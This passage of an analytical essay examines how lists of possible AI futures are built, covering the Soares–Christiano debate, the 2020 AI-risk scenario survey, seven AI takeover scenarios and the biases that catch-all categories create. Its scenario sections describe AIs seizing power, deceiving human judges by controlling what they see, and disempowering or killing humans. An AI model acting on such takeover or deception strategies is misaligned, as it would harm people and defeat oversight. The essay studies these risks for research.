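A related possibility is that the AI stores scans of our brains and sells them to aliens who care about us. Soares concedes that this is plausible and says he hasn't thought much about the details, but at least one theory of cooperation between distant civilizations has struck him as "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Another commenter called arguments like this a last desperate attempt by people who have given up on making AI safe. That may be a good reason not to rely on them, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. A better objection is that the numbers are guesses, and if the chance of being in such a simulation were one in a billion, the expected gain would be smaller than what the AI would give up.

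### Slight concern for humans

Christiano's main reply is that killing everyone would gain a superintelligence very little, which he estimates at between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing us would set the AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight, because it would have to build its first industries more carefully to keep pollution from making the Earth uninhabitable. He guesses that the delay would be about a month.

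The AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth that even a very weak preference for our survival would be enough for it to do so. Suppose the AI gives a value of 1 to using all of the Sun's light for its main goal, and that this value falls in proportion to the light it gives up. If sparing the Earth means giving up only sunlight, the AI will do so as long as it values our survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

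Humans have many preferences stronger than that. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would spend far more than this on protecting nature, helping aliens or honouring gods they hardly believe in. Minds seem to form preferences messily, and humanity would have made the AI and dealt with it for years, so he thinks there are many ways it could come to care about us a little. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI with thousands of small desires supports Christiano's argument. The more desires an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them can never be satisfied, but also that one of them favours keeping us alive.

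An AI that cares a little about humans could still harm us. It might care about something *like* humans instead. Soares points out that people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a similar attitude to us might replace us with an improved version, which Soares would count as killing us. Others in the debate note that a slightly kind AI could also be slightly cruel. The AI may also care too little to keep us alive, because providing air and food would take more resources while it is taking the planet apart.

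Soares didn't try to settle this in his exchange with Christiano and Shulman, saying that his post was about an AI that is completely indifferent to us. The real disagreement is over his belief that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe. Soares is probably right that we won't get such concern by accident if only a very precise kind would protect people, but an AI could easily end up with a protective kind if many vague ones would do. Nobody knows enough about how AIs form preferences to say which is the case, but Christiano's estimate of what an AI would give up to spare us makes complete confidence in our deaths hard to justify.

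Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, mostly for reasons other than a shortage of sunlight. AIs at war with one another might seize resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide the winner. A fairly weak AI might have to kill people to take power. Some AIs might dislike humans or be in a hurry.

### Whether departure stays on the list

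Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rebuts the most popular reason for expecting departure, which is that there is plenty of room elsewhere. Departure is still a possible outcome if the AI cares about us slightly, expects to gain something by sparing us, or has goals that really can be satisfied.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though there is a small chance that a brilliant doctor could save the friend's life but not prevent paralysis. In his exchange with Shulman, Soares also considered a future in which humanity survives but can never leave the solar system or develop advanced technology. He gave this outcome, a form of departure with a strict guard, a low but nonzero probability.

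Shulman thought the difference between "probably" and "almost certainly" was important. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If our deaths are not nearly certain, telling people that they are would be misleading, just as it would be wrong for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge. He cares most about what happens to the universe as a whole, and if AIs with worthless goals take nearly all of it, he considers humanity's exact fate secondary.

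Another commenter on his post guessed that if a misaligned AI takes over, there is a 50% chance that it kills more than 99% of people, and if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone. That makes the chance of extinction about 33%, which the commenter later decided was too high. The remaining 67% includes departure, but also futures in which a few million survivors hide in the ruins and futures in which everybody lives comfortably under an AI that makes all the decisions. Departure requires the AI to spare people and also to give up power over them, and an AI that had worked to take over might have little reason to give up that power.

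## What researchers put under "other": the survey of 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett gave researchers five AI disasters to choose from and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The sixth option let them measure what the other five left out, which is rarely done for lists of possible futures. They published a short version of the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

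The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 answered. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each scenario was to be the one that had happened. Their answers therefore don't measure how likely such a catastrophe is. The blogger Scott Alexander, describing the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, reports a median estimate of about 10% for that probability, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%.

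The survey records what its respondents believed in 2020. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the release of ChatGPT in 2022 significantly changed how experts saw AI progress, and results only a few years old may no longer hold.

### The five scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett picked the scenarios that earlier discussions had featured most.

- *Superintelligence*: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world and leaves very little of what people value.
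- *Influence-seeking AIs*: the second half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, ending with humans extinct or permanently without influence.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: the first half, in which humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- *War*: humans cause the catastrophe by fighting a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- *Misuse*: somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

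The survey's five scenarios are mostly pathways rather than end states. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone by a sixth route would have chosen "other", even though extinction is on almost every list of outcomes. The survey is therefore better evidence of missing pathways than of missing end states.

### Why the medians don't add up

The five named scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and similar means, between 15% and 18%. The median for "other" was 20% and the mean was 25%.

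The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, even though the catastrophe must have happened in one way or another. This often happens with medians, because a median is the middle answer and ignores how far away the other answers are. Suppose three people each divide 100% among three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%.

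The same thing happened with the three scenarios in which AIs take control. Their medians add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each respondent's three answers and then took the median of those totals, they got 50%.

### How much the researchers disagreed

Most respondents did not think the scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three a probability that low. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

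Another measure of disagreement is the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean. For the superintelligence scenario it was 13 percentage points, and across the six options it ranged from 9 to 18. If the respondents had been totally polarised, with six equal groups each certain of a different option, it would have been about 28. The actual distances were about a third to two-thirds of that.

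The respondents weren't confident in their answers either. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die), their median confidence was 2.

Professional background explains a little of the disagreement. From the paper's graphs, Alexander found that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried somewhat more about AIs with the wrong goals. He estimated the difference as very roughly 10% versus 15%.

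Most respondents (69%) also said they now gave superintelligence, the oldest scenario, a lower probability than in their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that respondents didn't necessarily find it less plausible in itself, because they may just have come to expect some other disaster first.

### What "other" contained

Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments. Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, and researchers had explored the rest in less detail than the five on the list. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett left the comments out of the published version, so outsiders know least about the survey's largest category.

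At least a few of the comments described variations on the three takeover scenarios, so the quarter of the probability that went to "other" did not all go to futures nobody had imagined. A respondent who expected the superintelligence scenario with one detail changed could have put it under "other". Because "other" combines several possibilities, it can also receive more probability than each named scenario even if every possibility within it is less likely than any of them.

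The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe may have added some odd cases to "other". It covered every existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Suppose nobody has built advanced AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that an advanced AI would have prevented ruins civilisation. A reader pointed out that this technically counts. It can't go under "war", because that category requires developments in AI to have contributed to the catastrophe, so it has to go under "other". The same applies to any natural plague that a better AI could have stopped.

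The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The team guesses that most respondents never thought of these cases and that the results are not badly distorted. This seems likely, though nobody can check it.

### Overlapping scenarios

The most serious fault in the design is that the five scenarios overlap. The descriptions remove some of the overlap. For instance, misuse excludes misuse in an AI-related war, and the scenario about easy-to-measure goals excludes cases where either of the other two takeovers also occurs. But in Christiano's account, influence-seeking AIs may try to take over during a crisis, and a war between countries would be one. If AI helped start the war and the AIs then used it to take over, a respondent has to decide whether the war or the takeover caused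 the catastrophe, so two people who expect the same events could give different answers.

The team had tested the questions in about ten calls, in which a volunteer filled in the survey while thinking aloud. Several times they made a change that one volunteer suggested, and the next volunteer suggested changing it back. One of these disagreements was about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Clarke later concluded that many of the survey's concepts couldn't be divided in a way that the great majority of participants would accept. He thought the team should have asked more open questions, or considered interviewing people instead. The team also hadn't written down in advance which hypotheses they would test, which makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

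How much the overlap matters depends on how the numbers are used. One reader used them to estimate that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on the hardest technical problems of AI safety. He thought the three takeover scenarios overlapped fairly little with war and misuse. A member of the team doubted that the numbers could support this estimate, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios did overlap, and no field of work corresponds to just one scenario. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and a takeover less likely. This last reason is the strongest, because it would hold even if the scenarios covered every outcome without overlapping.

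Another limit is that the respondents had already decided AI could be dangerous enough to spend their careers on, so their answers can't represent those of AI researchers in general. But they were the right people to ask which scenarios the field had neglected.

### Seven takeover scenarios

In 2021 Clarke and Martin published *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, which compares seven ways AI might take control. They define a takeover as a situation where AIs with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future.

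They sort the stories by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or several do, and whether the failure is one of outer alignment, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, or of inner alignment, as in Yudkowsky's.

| Scenario | Sudden jump? | How many AIs? | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | yes | one | outer or inner | One AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's |
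| Flash economy | yes | several | outer | AIs divide up industry between them and use up what humans need to live |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | no | many | outer | Easy-to-measure goals slowly gain influence at the expense of human ones |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | no | many | outer | AIs make the world look good to human judges by controlling what the judges see |
| Production web | no | many | outer | AIs maximise output until drinking water or oxygen runs out |
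| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | no | many | inner | Influence-seeking AIs take over, perhaps during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | no | one | outer or inner | One AI pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats all opposition |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations. The stories cover seven of them, because two of the stories allow either kind of failure. The missing combination is a sudden jump in which several AIs take over with goals that nobody chose. This combination isn't contradictory, so it may be a story that nobody had written yet.

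Three of the stories have no sudden jump, many AIs and outer misalignment. They differ in how far the AIs' goals are from what people want. In part 1 of *What failure looks like* the goals are fairly close, and Clarke and Martin think there is perhaps an even chance that the AIs leave some humans alone. In the production web the goals are much further away, and Clarke and Martin consider extinction the only likely result. In these stories, whether humanity is disempowered or goes extinct therefore depends on how far apart the goals are, which the yes-or-no answers don't record.

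All seven stories also involve AIs that can make long-term plans and are good at nearly everything. Clarke and Martin say they would welcome more stories about takeovers by AIs with narrower abilities.

### How much of the survey the seven cover

In a comment under the post, a co-author used the 2020 survey to estimate how much of the risk the seven stories cover. Respondents gave a combined 49% to the survey's three takeover scenarios, all of which are among the seven (the post calls the superintelligence scenario "brain in a box"). War and misuse, which the post doesn't cover because the danger in them comes from people, received a combined 26%. The remaining 25% went to "other".

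Some of the comments under "other" described variations that the post discusses, so the post covered more than about 50%. If everything under "other" had been such a variation, the total would have been 49 + 25, or about 75%. According to the comment, the true figure is between the two, and probably closer to 50%.

The 26% for war and misuse is puzzling because every named scenario in the published summary has a mean of at least 15%, so those two should total about 30%. A possible explanation is that the team asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means would come from slightly different groups of people. The discrepancy barely affects the estimate, which depends on the other two figures.

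The estimate is the share of probability that 75 people in 2020, most of them not very confident, gave to stories like these seven. If they were all wrong about where the danger lies, the seven could cover much less or much more of the real risk.

### Surveys and scenarios since 2020

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the question with a catch-all option. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated each of 24 risks separately. Such ratings don't have to add up to 100%, so they can't show how much probability the list misses. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, but the published results don't divide this among scenarios. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over, a scenario that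 would have counted as misuse in the 2020 survey.

Surveys can also avoid a fixed list by asking an open question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand and concluded that existential threats are not what concerns most of these researchers. An open question lets people mention dangers that a list might miss. But if someone answers "unemployment" or "disinformation", we don't learn how they think AI would cause an existential catastrophe if it did.

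Meanwhile, people have written up several scenarios that would probably have counted as "other" in 2020. Gradual disempowerment is the best known, at least in the version where every AI does what its user wants. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event with an "accumulative" one. Clarke's own *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, from 2022, contains at least three more:

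- *Value erosion*: competition shapes the future more and more and leaves humanity powerless, although people never explicitly lose control to AI.
- *A "lame" future*: people use AI to lock in values or institutions that they haven't thought about enough, and the long-run future is much worse than it could have been.
- *Threats between AIs*: powerful AIs try to get their way by threatening to create digital people who suffer.

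Some of the newer outcomes fit the old list. Clarke also includes a small group that uses AI to rule the world indefinitely, but Alexander had already put such dictators and oligarchs under misuse. Dai and Kokotajlo added entries to their public list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* in August 2021. One of these, about narrow AI tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper, would also have counted as misuse in 2020.

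These write-ups are scattered, so AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* had to draw on papers, blog posts and shared Google documents. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review now under way by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, says that the field still has no consolidated overview of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The review asks experts to send in documents its search has missed, but accepts only those that are publicly accessible and have an identifiable author and a stable address, so it would again miss a scenario that exists only in a respondent's unpublished comment from 2020.

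## Why no fixed number of futures has been established

A more thorough search would find more scenarios, but it could never show that the list was complete. Anyone who claims an exact number of possible outcomes needs a reason why there can't be another.

In the Meaning in the Age of AI essay *Four Ways This Ends* (2026), the philosopher and meditation teacher Jesse Walker writes that the question of where AI is going has "four honest answers", but he doesn't explain why there are four. He gives doom a probability of 10–15%, stagnation 15–20%, dystopia 25–35% and utopia 30–40%, with no "other" category. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 95%, and he doesn't explain where the remaining 5% belongs. In his stagnation scenario, an AI accident leads governments to restrict the technology, so a world in which AI simply stops improving has no obvious place on the list. Walker admits that the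 boundaries are blurry and calls the categories "useful for thinking, not for betting". That is a sensible way to use them, but it doesn't show that there are exactly four possible outcomes.

### Complete or informative

A catch-all category makes any list of futures complete, but it may include futures that have nothing in common. An author can instead describe each future by what happens in it, as Tegmark did, but the list may then miss some possibilities.

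Bostrom's 2013 classes and Critch and Tsimerman's omnicide tree avoid a catch-all category only by using categories as broad as "flawed realisation" and "unintentional". More questions would narrow such categories. For example, one could divide unintentional disasters into famines, failed climate projects and economic collapses, but the list would also need a category for all other unintentional disasters, unless someone proved that there were no other kinds.

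### Splitting and merging

Even a perfect partition, which covers every future and counts none twice, doesn't settle how many futures there are, because the same futures can be divided more or less finely. The four categories given earlier were no superintelligence, extinction, survival without power and survival with power. Someone who sees little difference between extinction and survival without power can merge them and have three. Someone who cares whether AIs outlive us can split extinction in two and have five. Also splitting survival without power into comfortable and miserable lives makes six.

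Merging categories alone can produce many different lists. There are 15 ways to group four categories, including keeping them all separate and putting them all together. For twelve categories, there are more than 4.2 million.

A defender of a fixed number could reply that some ways of dividing things up are better than others. Chemists could group the elements however they liked, but the number of elements isn't arbitrary. Atoms with the same number of protons behave in nearly the same way chemically, and no atom has a fraction of a proton. If futures came in kinds this distinct, we could count them.

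Nobody has found a property that divides futures into distinct kinds the way the number of protons divides atoms into elements. Bostrom's argument that civilization must eventually settle into a stable end state comes closest, but there could be very many stable states. Most of what people care about, such as how much freedom they have or what share of the world's resources they control, also varies by degree.

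### Five scenarios from nine parameters

Professional planners often produce a small number of futures by design. In the standard method, they choose the two uncertainties that seem most important, give each two possible values and write a story for each of the four combinations.

OECD (2024) used a grid of this kind as its main guide. One variable was whether the world's governing institutions make AI safe and responsible, and the other was whether they make it inclusive and accessible. The four resulting scenarios are an ideal one in which the institutions do both, a worst case in which they do neither, and two in which they do only one. A third yes-or-no variable would have doubled the number of scenarios to eight.

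The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also places its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-off) along two variables. AI progress is either fast or gradual, and the most advanced development is either concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among several. This gives only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced AI* that the variables "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

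The two variables are mainly a guide for readers. To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most relevant and independent, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether the United States, China and the EU sign a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no factors have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After expert feedback, it settled on five scenarios, each with two endings.

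The team left out some futures that could easily happen because it judged them less relevant. It excluded worlds where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. This decision covered 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter, because it fixed two of the nine answers.

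Another exclusion was probably a mistake. The team ruled out futures without an international agreement where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That combination is impossible if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese company is two years ahead, the leading American company is behind it, and therefore less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes every future without an international agreement where a Chinese developer leads by at least a year.

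The method still has advantages. The think tank published its factors and its reasons for discarding combinations, so other people can find such gaps. The team also revised its initial assumption that an arms race would end in open conflict, adding a long standoff as a second ending after experts suggested one.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), also uses expert judgement to help combine six uncertainties into five scenarios. Both projects may have ended up with five because busy officials would not read a much longer list.

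### Different outcomes in different places

Most lists treat the future as if the whole world had to share one outcome, but neighbouring countries could have different ones.

If a future can contain any mixture of the outcomes on a list, *n* outcomes give 2ⁿ − 1 mixtures, counting those with only one outcome. Four outcomes give 15, and Tegmark's twelve would give 4,095. Many of these mixtures are contradictory, since humanity can't be both extinct and alive, but a small fraction of 4,095 would still be a long list.

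Classifying each future by what happens to most people would keep a mixed future from falling into several categories, but a world where 51% of people live well and 49% are slaves would then count as good coexistence.

A better reply is that superintelligence could make mixtures rare, because one AI or one country that gains control of everything can impose the same outcome everywhere. This may be right, but it depends on there being a single winner, which need not treat every place alike. In one ending of Take-off, rival AIs build a joint successor that colonises hundreds of star systems for its own purposes. Because a few of the original AIs had some sympathy for people, it spares parts of the Earth with a combined area the size of North America. Humans live there in comfort but can't leave. This is disempowerment in one place and goal capture nearly everywhere else, with one AI in charge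 of both.

### Outcomes that follow one another

The same ending also includes several outcomes, one after another. In 2030 AI systems run whole organisations and the economy is booming. Two years later the AI systems seize power. By 2196 the people in the safe zones have so few children that only 220 million are left, and if the decline continued, humanity would die out.

Suppose the world can be in one of four states, including extinction, and we check it on three dates. Even though extinction is permanent, there are 40 possible histories. Humans survive in 27 of them and die out in 13.

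Choosing one date reduces the 40 back to four. Changes over time are therefore an objection only to a list meant to cover the whole future. But a list for the year 3000 leaves out what happens before then, which will matter a great deal to someone born in 2030.

### Futures nobody has thought of

Mixtures and sequences combine outcomes that someone has already described. A list can also lack outcomes that nobody has imagined, though nobody can give an example of one.

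The philosopher Kyle Stanford found indirect evidence for such gaps in the history of science. *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future*, an essay on what his work means for futures studies, summarises the argument of his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well, and later scientists came up with a completely different theory that fitted it just as well. For example, the evidence that persuaded people of Aristotle's mechanics supported Descartes's equally well, and the evidence for Descartes's supported Newton's. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

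The problem undermines any argument that rules out possibilities until one is left, because such an argument works only if the original list included the right answer. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to bring paradise because extinction, dictatorship and stagnation all seem unlikely.

Another philosopher, Stathis Psillos, replies that old and new theories have more in common than Stanford suggests. He adds that modern theories are more precise and have passed harder tests, which leaves less room for unknown rivals. In 2019 Stanford answered that today's scientists may be worse than their predecessors at finding radically new ideas, because funding and careers depend on working within accepted ones.

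It isn't obvious how much of this applies to the future of AI. Stanford can draw on centuries of theories, but there is no record of superintelligences to check predictions against. The only record is the much shorter one of the lists themselves, and it partly supports Psillos. Most of the scenarios that people have written up since the 2020 survey are new pathways. Gradual disempowerment, for example, was a new account of how people might lose power, which was already a familiar outcome. This suggests that the list of broad end states may be nearly complete, even though the list of routes to them is not. However, "humans lose power" is so broad that it would cover almost any surprise, so the fact that the category has survived is weak evidence that we know what could happen.

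Superintelligence gives a further reason to expect gaps. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that existing models of the future would then stop working. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". An author can't work out what a much cleverer mind would do without being just as clever.

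We can list every possible result of a chess game because the rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw. Physics limits what a superintelligence can do, but no set of rules defines all the ways its existence could matter to us. A common and reasonable reply uses chess to support a narrower prediction. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, and we might likewise foresee that a superintelligence will get what it wants without knowing how.

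### A forecast with "other" in it

If a list of outcomes may be incomplete, a forecaster can reserve some probability for outcomes not on it. Suppose a forecaster asks how things will stand in 2100, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. The first column below shows her probabilities, in percent, for categories that don't overlap.

| Future | Full list | "Other" dropped | Departure added |
|---|---|---|---|
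| Extinction | 15 | 18.75 | 15 |
| Disempowerment | 25 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Rule by a few humans | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Good coexistence | 30 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Departure | – | – | 8 |
| Other | 20 | – | 12 |

An editor removes "Other" from a chart because it looks untidy, then rescales the remaining figures to add up to 100%. The named futures had 80% between them, so dividing by 0.8 raises each figure by a quarter. Extinction goes from 15% to 18.75%, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The rescaled figures would be correct only if the forecaster had found out that nothing outside the list could happen.

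She then reads about departure for the first time and gives it 8%. Departure had been part of "other", so she takes the 8 points from there and changes nothing else. The editor's chart has no "other" category, so adding departure at 8% means reducing every other figure by 8%. Extinction falls from 18.75% to 17.25% only because someone mentioned departure.

Economists and philosophers call such a discovery *growing awareness*. It differs from ordinary learning, in which people find out which of the possibilities they already know about is true. In "'Reverse Bayesianism'" (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people become aware of something new, the ratios between their old probabilities should stay the same. The forecaster follows this rule by keeping the ratio of her probabilities for extinction and disempowerment at 15 to 25 after she hears of departure.

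The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that the rule doesn't always hold, because a new possibility can change how we see the old ones. Suppose the forecaster expected good coexistence because she thought people would be safe once AIs did what their users wanted. The idea of gradual disempowerment would then give her a reason to lower her figure for good coexistence in particular, while her reasons for expecting a plague or a war might be unaffected. Steele and Stefánsson seem right. The rule works for discoveries like departure in the table, which don't affect the reasons behind the other figures.

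Taking the probability of every new future from "other" also has a drawback. If the forecaster made five discoveries and each took 40% of what was left in the category, "other" would shrink from 20% to about 1.6%. She would be almost certain that her list was complete, even though she had just found it incomplete five times. After a few discoveries, it may be more reasonable to raise the probability of "other" and lower the probabilities of the named futures.

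### Evidence and the catch-all

New evidence raises another problem. Suppose that in 2060 AIs make most major decisions in large companies. The forecaster thinks that this was 80% likely if the world is heading for disempowerment and 40% likely if it is heading for any of the other three named futures on her original list. The evidence should therefore make disempowerment more probable. To calculate the new figure, she multiplies each old probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the total:

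P(disempowerment | evidence) = (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.42 + 0.2*q*)

The 0.42 comes from the four named futures, and *q* is how likely the evidence was if the world is heading for something else. Nobody can say what *q* is, because "something else" doesn't describe a particular world. The probability of disempowerment rises from 25% to 48% if *q* is 0, but only to 32% if *q* is 1.

Philosophers of science face the same difficulty with the *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the theories anyone has proposed is true. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, discussed the problem in *Scientific Inference* (1970). A definite theory can make a measurement probable or improbable, but the catch-all covers countless unknown theories, some of which would predict the measurement and some of which wouldn't.

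The forecaster could assume that "other" predicts the evidence as well as her named futures do on average. Disempowerment would then rise to 38%, and "other" would stay at 20%. But under this assumption, "other" would stay at 20% whatever happened, even though a series of surprises should make us suspect that the list is missing something.

We can still compare named futures. Whatever the value of *q*, disempowerment was 5/3 times as likely as extinction before the evidence and is 10/3 times as likely after it. We can therefore use evidence to learn which of two described futures has become more likely relative to the other, even if it doesn't determine the exact probability of either.

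### Experiments with missing categories

So far the forecaster has been careful. Experiments show that real people have trouble reserving enough probability for what a list leaves out.

The best-known study, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief), plus "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of these named branches removed. Everyone had to imagine 100 delayed trips and divide them among the categories they saw. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

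If people had noticed which branches were missing, they would have added those branches' share to "other". The table uses figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Its last column adds up what people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the removed branches.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share due to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
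| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only a small part of the missing share to "other" and most of it to the categories they could still see. As a result, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the first shortened version. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still gave "other" less than half of the share it should have received. The groups of mechanics were small and contained different people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

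A second study by Slovic and colleagues found the same effect, and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

Later researchers disagreed about why this happens. The obvious explanation is that people judge by what comes easily to mind, so they overlook missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found support for this and added that vague categories can make the problem worse, because people who are unsure where a cause belongs may put it under a named branch instead of "other".

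Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. In one experiment, people estimated on average a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Other people, given the same natural causes in three categories, estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler call dividing a description into parts this way *unpacking*. Unpacking a possibility makes it seem more likely, while unpacking its alternatives has the opposite effect.

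The number of categories on a list also affects the probability people give each one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every category an equal share and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Their first two studies found this pattern for separate events and for continuous quantities. Two more found that it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, and a fifth found it even among leading experts in decision analysis.

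In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several older experiments on a related effect with 603 American participants. According to Peer Community In, which organises reviews of such studies, they confirmed the effect in most situations, but it was weaker than in the original experiments. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* shows that letting people give a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias.

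### What this means for AI forecasts

These experiments covered subjects such as cars and causes of death, and the effects could be larger or smaller for AI. But people are less inclined to give each listed outcome an equal probability when they know more about the subject. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so there is little reason to expect forecasters to avoid this tendency.

The number of categories on a list could change the probabilities people report. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a person's answer as a weighted average of what they believe about an event and an equal share for each category. Suppose someone believes extinction has a 10% chance and gives the equal share a weight of 30%, a figure invented for this example. On a list with *K* categories, their answer would be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × (100% / *K*), which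 is 22% with two categories, 13% with five and 9.5% with twelve. Two surveys could therefore report very different probabilities of extinction even if their respondents believed exactly the same thing.

The biases can also work in opposite directions, so an incomplete list does not always make people too calm. A list of 95 AI catastrophes divides disaster into many specific cases and may make it seem more likely than it is. A list with one entry for disaster and eleven for other outcomes could make disaster seem less likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable, whatever the evidence.

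The figure for "other" is particularly hard to interpret. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave it about a quarter of the total on average, so they were aware that the list had gaps. But the car experiments suggest that people give too little to "other" even after a warning, so a quarter may still have been too low. Researchers can't check this, because they can't add the missing outcomes to the list and see what share respondents give them.

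Survey organisers could at least measure how their list of categories affects the answers. They could randomly give half of the respondents a list with "AI catastrophe" as one category and the other half a list that splits it into five. If the probabilities for the five added up to much more than the probability for the single category, readers would know how far to trust either figure.

### A list whose completeness follows from an argument

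To justify a fixed number of outcomes, someone would have to derive the categories from premises and show that the premises rule out any other case. Impagliazzo did this for his five worlds of computational complexity. Bostrom's simulation argument, from his 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", is closer in subject to superintelligence.

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

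1. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become technologically mature.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

He reaches this conclusion by counting people. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, *f*ᵢ the fraction of mature ones interested in running ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If every simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

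*f* = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

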